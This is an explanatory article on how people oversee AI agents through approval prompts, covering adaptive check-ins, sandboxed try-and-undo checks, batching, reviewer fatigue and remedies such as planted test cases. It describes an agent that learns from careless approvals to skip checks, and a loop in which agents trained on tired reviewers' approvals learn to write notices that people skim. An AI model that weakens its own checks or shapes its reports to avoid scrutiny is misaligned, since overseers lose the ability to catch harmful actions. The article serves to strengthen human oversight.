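An agent that learns from approvals in real work can also mistake careless approval for a preference for fewer checks. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adapts how often it checks in. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and began to skip the plan check for low-risk work. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so the same inference would apply to the average user, and many people who click without reading would get fewer checks. Hedwig never lets a learned preference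 override its checks for serious risks, such as changes to security-sensitive files, and any system that learns from approvals should have such a limit.

### Trying first and undoing

The systems above try to predict whether an action is acceptable. Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, runs each command in a closed-off copy of the agent's workspace before deciding. It saves the state of the workspace first, then records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent. It then shortens the record to a report of the files that changed, the passwords or keys the command read, and its attempts to connect to other computers. In one case, this reduced a 165-kilobyte record to 3.4 kilobytes. A model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command. Caper keeps the changes unless the command is blocked, in which case it restores the saved state and tells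 the agent why.

In that case the agent had run a script meant to check which outside packages a program needs. The command looked routine, but the report showed the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside computers, so the model blocked it.

The researchers compared Caper with six other systems on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command deleted or overwrote files. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless tasks that used the same commands. Its lead was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where more of the danger was visible in the command itself. In that set, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others.

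So Caper can remove most notices about local commands without assuming they are safe. But like YoloFS, it cannot undo anything outside the computer, so it cuts off outbound network access while it runs a command.

Undo also makes it safer to **group requests**. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so the reviewer can judge related actions together. For deletions, the agent could move 40 temporary files to a recoverable folder and send one notice listing them. The list should be short enough to read and contain only one kind of action. Permanent deletions need their own notices, because if "old-test" were item 31 among the temporary files, the administrator could easily approve it with the rest.

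### Watching and interrupting instead

Experienced users often let agents work without approving each action. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and Anthropic infers from this that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

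The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. Users who have turned approvals off can stop a bad action only by interrupting, whereas users who approve each action can refuse it. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people paid less attention overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Nobody can watch everything when the agent works for long periods, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

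People were also less involved in complicated work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

The agent partly makes up for this by stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops in the study were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

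Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says oversight should instead ensure that people can intervene when needed. This is a strong argument against asking about every action, but a weak one against asking about irreversible actions, because intervening afterward would be too late. If 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as in the study, the busy operations agent would send about eight notices a day.

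Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare results before release. A manager watching an agent negotiate with suppliers can't catch a mistake this way once the agent has sent an offer.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Someone still has to read the remaining notices, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually makes people worse at this ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they have to step in. For example, an administrator who has let an agent manage storage for two years may no longer know which services use which volumes.

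They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve notices that are confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, the agent learns to write more such notices, which people read even less carefully.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields, on people who write essays with a chatbot, and on developers who take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. None of this research follows people who approve agents' actions over months or years and measures whether they catch fewer mistakes. The decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, happened within single sessions, too fast for lost skills to explain.

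Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. Their reply to the first, that people will adapt as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns results to read, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They agree with the second that better tools and explanations would help, but not that these are enough, since a tired reviewer also skims a good explanation. Their reply to the third, that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, is that nobody has shown this yet and that training on tired people's preferences could make the problem worse. This last reply seems right as long as serious mistakes still happen, because safer agents would do less damage but also give reviewers even fewer reasons to read the notices.

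Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for developers and employers but did not test them. The best evidence for several of these remedies comes from settings without AI agents.

**Varied prompts.** People will probably get used to changes in how notices look, and the study of medical reminders by Ancker and colleagues suggests that repeated content is the larger problem. So it seems better to remove repeated requests and vary the rest where the actions differ. For example, a notice about a live volume could show in large type the name of any service that uses it, omitting that line if none does.

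**Active responses.** In the experiment with photographs of meals, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when the design made them think first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The question has to be about the fact that determines whether the action is safe. If the administrator has to type "old-test" before a deletion, that shows they have read the name, which was misleading. Asking them to pick from a list which service last wrote to the volume would require them to check the evidence. An employer could also have the administrator mark the volumes that are safe to delete before the agent proposes any, and send a notice only if the agent's list differs from the administrator's.

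Used on every request, such steps would become another habit, so they only make sense for a few notices a day.

**Planted test cases.** An employer can occasionally send a notice for an invented dangerous action and see whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic did this safely in an experiment with paid testers by changing only the text of the prompt. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to some X-ray scans of luggage.

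Unlike override rates and response times, planted cases come with known right answers. But judging one person takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has an observed catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Planted cases could also make reading the notices worthwhile again. Once the operations agent has become ten times safer, only about 4% of the filter's roughly four notices a day are about dangerous actions. Adding one planted case a day would raise the share of notices that deserve a refusal to about 23%. This works only if the planted cases resemble real ones. If they are all as obvious as "delete everything", reviewers will learn to look for those and still approve the deletion of "old-test".

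Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate staff. They suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

**Breaks and rotation.** If fatigue caused the testers' decline, replacing each person before the fiftieth prompt would at best have kept the catch rate near 17%. Rotation therefore doesn't fix a prompt that people ignore from the start. It also has a drawback when the reviewer's knowledge matters. A colleague who takes over at noon may be more alert than the administrator, but may not know that payroll moved to "old-test" last month.

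**A second reviewer.** If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each catch 90% of dangerous actions would together catch 99%, and two who each catch 13.6%, like the testers, would catch about 25%. In practice they would do worse, because both see the same misleading label and each may rely on the other to check it. The second reviewer should at least decide without seeing the first one's answer, and ideally know things the first doesn't. For "old-test", someone from payroll would be a better choice than another administrator.

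**Practice and incentives.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so they can still tell a good action from a bad one. They also want employers to remove targets that reward speed and to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. Separating them is difficult with coding agents, because the person who reads the notice is usually the one waiting for the task to finish. For the few actions that could do lasting damage, a company could send the notice to whoever would bear the loss.
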